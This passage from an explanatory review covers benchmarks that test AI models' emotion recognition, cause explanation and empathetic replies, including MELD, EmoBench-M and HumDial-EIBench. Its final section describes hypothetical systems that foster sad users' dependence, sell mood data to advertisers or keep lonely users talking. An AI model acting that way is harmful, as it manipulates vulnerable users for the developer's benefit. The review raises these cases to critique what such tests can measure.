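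A system had to output pairs of lines, one expressing an emotion and one containing its cause, and label the emotion. A pair counted only if both lines and the label were right. The score was a weighted F1 over six emotions, excluding neutral. In a text-only version, the system had to pick out the words that expressed the cause.

| Task | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Cause line, using words, voice and picture | 19.3 | 37.7 |
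| Cause words, with credit for partial overlap | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| Cause words, exact match | – | 23.0 |

Much of the gap between these scores and the 70 on MELD comes from the scoring. CLEAR's weighted F1 on MELD falls from 70 to 59 when the neutral lines are excluded. In the competition's test set, emotional lines with at least one cause have an average of 1.4, and a system has to find them all.

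A system can nevertheless do fairly well without working out any causes. *JMI at SemEval 2024 Task 3* (2024), by one of the competing teams, reports that 50% of the causes in the original dataset are in the emotional line itself. Suppose the same is true of the test set, which has 1,821 emotional lines and 2,462 pairs. A system that named these emotions as well as CLEAR does, and always gave the line itself as the cause, would find about 0.59 × 0.50 × 2,462 = 726 pairs. If it labelled the right number of lines as emotional, its score would be roughly

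$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 726}{1821 + 2462} \approx 0.34$$

The teams in second and third place scored 34.6 and 34.4. They probably named emotions less accurately than CLEAR, so their methods for finding causes may well have helped, but a score in the mid-thirties is not evidence of that by itself. The same shortcut would score 57 if every emotion were named correctly, so a system that really found causes could do much better.

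The annotations also support the earlier finding that MELD is largely a test of reading. In the full dataset, fewer than 5% of emotional lines have a cause that annotators found only in the voice or picture.

### Explaining the cause in words

Pointing to a line explains little about an emotion. The correct answer for Phoebe's disgust is the number of her own line, which a system can give without detecting the kiss.

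In *Generative Emotion Cause Explanation in Multimodal Conversations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had graduate students write explanations for 7,273 MELD clips, essentially every line with an emotion other than neutral. The explanations average 14.4 words, compared with 8.6 in an earlier dataset of the same kind. The students watched the dialogue only up to the end of the target line and looked for evidence in the words, voice and picture.

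For each clip, two students each wrote an explanation. A program then compared the explanations using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. If the score was above 0.75, three other students voted on the final version. Otherwise, the annotators discussed the clip until they agreed. This check may have been weak, because even unrelated sentences often score above 0.8 with BERTScore's default English model. A threshold of 0.75 is demanding only with a different model or a rescaled score.

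The task also takes MELD's emotion labels as given. Since MELD's annotators probably split two to one on most lines, many of these explanations concern an emotion they disagreed on.

FAME-Net, the system that Wang, Yang and colleagues built for the task, adds facial expressions to a model that takes in video and text. It beat other systems on most of the standard measures of how closely the output matches the reference text. Such measures can miss serious errors, since "Rachel gives up because Joey doesn't understand her" and "Joey gives up because Rachel doesn't understand him" reverse the roles but contain nearly the same words.

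### EmoBench-M

EmoBench-M (2025) covers a wider range of emotional material, with 5,646 test items in 13 scenarios at three levels. All of the items come from existing datasets:

- The foundational level uses acted speech and singing from RAVDESS, opinion videos from CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, and videos of people commenting on stocks.
- The conversational level uses MELD, two versions of the Chinese collection CH-SIMS, clips from the 2023 edition of the MER challenge, and MC-EIU, which has labels for both emotion and intent.
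- The socially complex level uses UR-FUNNY for humour, the sitcom dataset MUStARD for sarcasm, and SMILE, in which a system explains why an audience laughed.

Three graduate students reviewed the clips, and the benchmark's creators dropped any whose original label most of the students rejected. The creators also sampled rare emotions more often to balance the set. As a result, the MELD portion has clearer examples and a more even mix of emotions than MELD itself.

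Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best overall score in the original comparison, which covered models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Scenario | Random guessing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | 16.6 | 63.3 | 54 |
| Acted speech | 12.5 | 55.8 | 82 |
| Opinions (CMU-MOSI) | 33.3 | 68.8 | 60 |
| Opinions (CMU-MOSEI) | 33.3 | 63.5 | 58 |
| Stock comments | 20.0 | 55.6 | 56 |
| Dialogue (MER 2023) | 16.6 | 64.2 | 90 |
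| Presentations (CH-SIMS v2) | 33.3 | 70.9 | 86 |
| Dialogue (CH-SIMS) | 33.3 | 71.9 | 96 |
| Emotion and intent together | 1.8 | 11.1 | 72 |
| MELD | 14.2 | 48.7 | 78 |
| Humour | 50.0 | 79.2 | 44 |
| Sarcasm | 50.0 | 64.8 | 74 |
| Explaining laughter | – | 71.9 | 100 |

People averaged 73.0 over the three levels, and Gemini averaged 62.3. The gap was widest in conversation, at 31 points. The scenario that combines emotion and intent accounts for 12 of those points, because a system has to pick the right one of 56 combinations.

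On the socially complex level, Gemini scored 72.0 and people scored 72.7, but the small gap is misleading. People scored 44% on humour, below random guessing, which the benchmark's creators attribute to cultural differences between the participants and the material. Gemini was well behind people on sarcasm and on explaining laughter.

The human score of 78% on MELD is useful because few people have taken MELD as a test. The score comes from clips whose labels reviewers had already confirmed, so people would probably score lower on the full test set. All the human scores are even numbers, which suggests each scenario used about 50 items. If so, the margin of error on the 78% is about 11 points.

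Only the 80 laughter items in EmoBench-M require an explanation. The other 99% of the benchmark consists of choosing labels, and no item requires the system to reply to anyone. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the explanations, and its grades correlated with human judgments at 0.40. The text-similarity measures BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore correlated with human judgments at 0.29 to 0.32. These correlations are all weak, which is also a reason for caution about the scores for explaining causes in *Friends*.

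### Tests with spoken dialogue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HumDial-EIBench*, tested eight models that take in audio, using 1,077 samples in Chinese and English. A language model wrote most of the scripts and 52 people acted them out, so the voices are human but the conversations are not spontaneous. The benchmark has four tasks:

1. The model hears a dialogue of three to five turns and chooses the order in which the speaker's emotions changed. One wrong option might have the right emotions in the wrong order.
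2. It chooses the unstated cause of the speaker's emotion. The wrong options are facts that the speaker really mentioned but that did not cause the feeling.
3. It replies aloud. Two language models grade the empathy of the words from 1 to 5, and ten listeners grade the voice.
4. It identifies the emotion in a single sentence, with a tone that either fits or contradicts the words.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the order of emotions (88%) and on causes (80%), where random guessing gets 25%. All eight models did worse when tone and words conflicted. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 88% to 22% in Chinese, while Gemini fell from 70% to 62% in English. Each figure seems to rest on 50 recordings, so the margin of error is around 10 points, but Qwen's drop is far too large to be chance.

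*AEQ-Bench* (2026) uses some MELD clips to test empathy in omni models. The models reply to the speaker instead of labelling the emotion. They also judge the empathy of other models' replies, and the researchers compare these judgments with human ones. GPT produced the most human-like and empathetic replies, closely followed by Qwen-Omni.

### Written tests designed for people

Language models do much better when a test describes the situation in writing. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people. The tests present short situations with multiple-choice answers. In some, the test-taker predicts what a person would feel, and in others, chooses the best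 way to handle an emotion. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new items for each test, and 467 people took the original and new versions. The two versions were about equally difficult, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46. A model can therefore both answer existing test items and write usable new ones.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The human average comes from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the people and the models did not take them under the same conditions. The tests had also been in use for years, so some items or answers may have been in the models' training data.

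Parks and colleagues raise broader objections in discussing a separate study that gave models the STEU, one of the same five tests. The STEU describes 42 situations, and the test-taker chooses the most likely emotion for each. Parks and colleagues point out that a correct answer does not show whether the model would then do anything helpful, that the test reflects Western norms for showing emotion, and that each item is a single question instead of a conversation. People also rated some of the models' "wrong" answers as plausible, so the STEU's answer key can be challenged in the same way as MELD's gold labels.

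The separate study also used a personality questionnaire with statements about the test-taker's own emotions. A model's answers are hard to interpret because the statements apply only if it has feelings to report.

The models' advantage on written tests is consistent with their poor results on clips, because a written situation already contains the relevant facts and the model does not have to detect a frown or a flat voice. Choosing the best of several written actions is also easier than deciding what to say to someone who is upset. Parks and colleagues describe a more demanding test, SAGE, in which a model talks with another language model that plays a person with hidden goals and an emotion score that changes during the conversation. The final score indicates how well the model handled the person, but a simulated person may not react as a real one would.

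### Whether naming predicts the rest

Few studies measure both recognition and response in the same models. In their survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate branches of research and note that relatively few methods combine them.

HumDial-EIBench has scores for both, so its published results allow a rough check. The task of identifying the order of emotions is the closest to naming. Across the models, accuracy on that task has the following correlations with the other scores:

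| Other score | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cause | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Empathy of the words, graded by Qwen3-Omni | −0.11 | 0.77 |
| Empathy of the words, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Empathy of the voice, graded by listeners | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The English column leaves out Kimi-Audio, which often replied in Chinese. In English, models that followed emotions better also tended to give better replies. In Chinese, whether this holds depends on which model grades the replies, mostly because of Freeze-Omni, a weak system that identified the order of emotions only 16% of the time. Qwen3-Omni gave Freeze-Omni's replies the second-highest grade of the eight systems, and Gemini gave them the lowest. Without Freeze-Omni, the Chinese correlation between following emotions and Gemini's grades falls from 0.72 to 0.37.

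With only eight models, even a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94. Newer and larger models also tend to do better at everything, so a high correlation would not show that recognizing emotions improves the replies.

A model can be better at one of these abilities than another. Step-Audio-2-mini identified the order of emotions 35% of the time but the cause 72% of the time, while Doubao-realtime was better at the order (68%) than the cause (53%). In Chinese, GPT-4o-audio's replies had the most empathetic words and the least empathetic voice.

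Other studies compare recognition with reasoning. *Seeing is Not Understanding* (2025) tested nine models on images and text from Reddit. The models did well at basic perception but poorly on questions that required deeper reasoning, especially about sarcasm. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall but had the same weakness. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two families of models pictures of people in conversation, the text of what they said, or both. The pictures affected how well the models recognized emotions but had no significant effect on how well they reasoned about them.

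*MME-Emotion*, a benchmark presented at a 2026 conference, found a gap in the other direction. The 20 models it tested averaged 29% for recognition and 50% for the quality of their reasoning. This suggests that a model can give a respectable explanation and still choose the wrong label. The two scores use different scales, however, so the gap does not prove that models reason better than they recognize.

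A MELD score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the other abilities directly. A model that gets nearly every emotion wrong will probably struggle to respond well, but among models that name emotions reasonably well, there is too little evidence to predict which will give better replies.

### Feelings and motives

These tests score only outputs, so a model could pass all of them without feeling anything. Parks and colleagues see no reason to think that current AI systems are conscious, and they define emotional intelligence for AI by what a system does. Not everyone is so confident, but these tests cannot settle whether a system is conscious.

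A good result also doesn't show that a system will use what it infers for the user's benefit. A companion app that recognizes sadness can use that information to comfort someone or to choose when to sell them something. Parks and colleagues, whose work was funded by the AI company Inflection AI, describe a chatbot that encourages sad users to rely on it instead of on other people, and another that sells information about users' moods to advertisers. They argue that such systems are less emotionally intelligent than ones that support the user. Whether or not the definition of emotional intelligence should include goodwill, a recognition test would give equally accurate helpful and manipulative systems the same score.

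Grading replies for empathy does not solve this problem. A warm reply to a lonely user could earn full marks even if the developer had trained the model to keep that user talking as long as possible. To detect this, a tester would need to include situations where the developer's interests conflict with the user's, and follow users long enough to see whether they end up better off.
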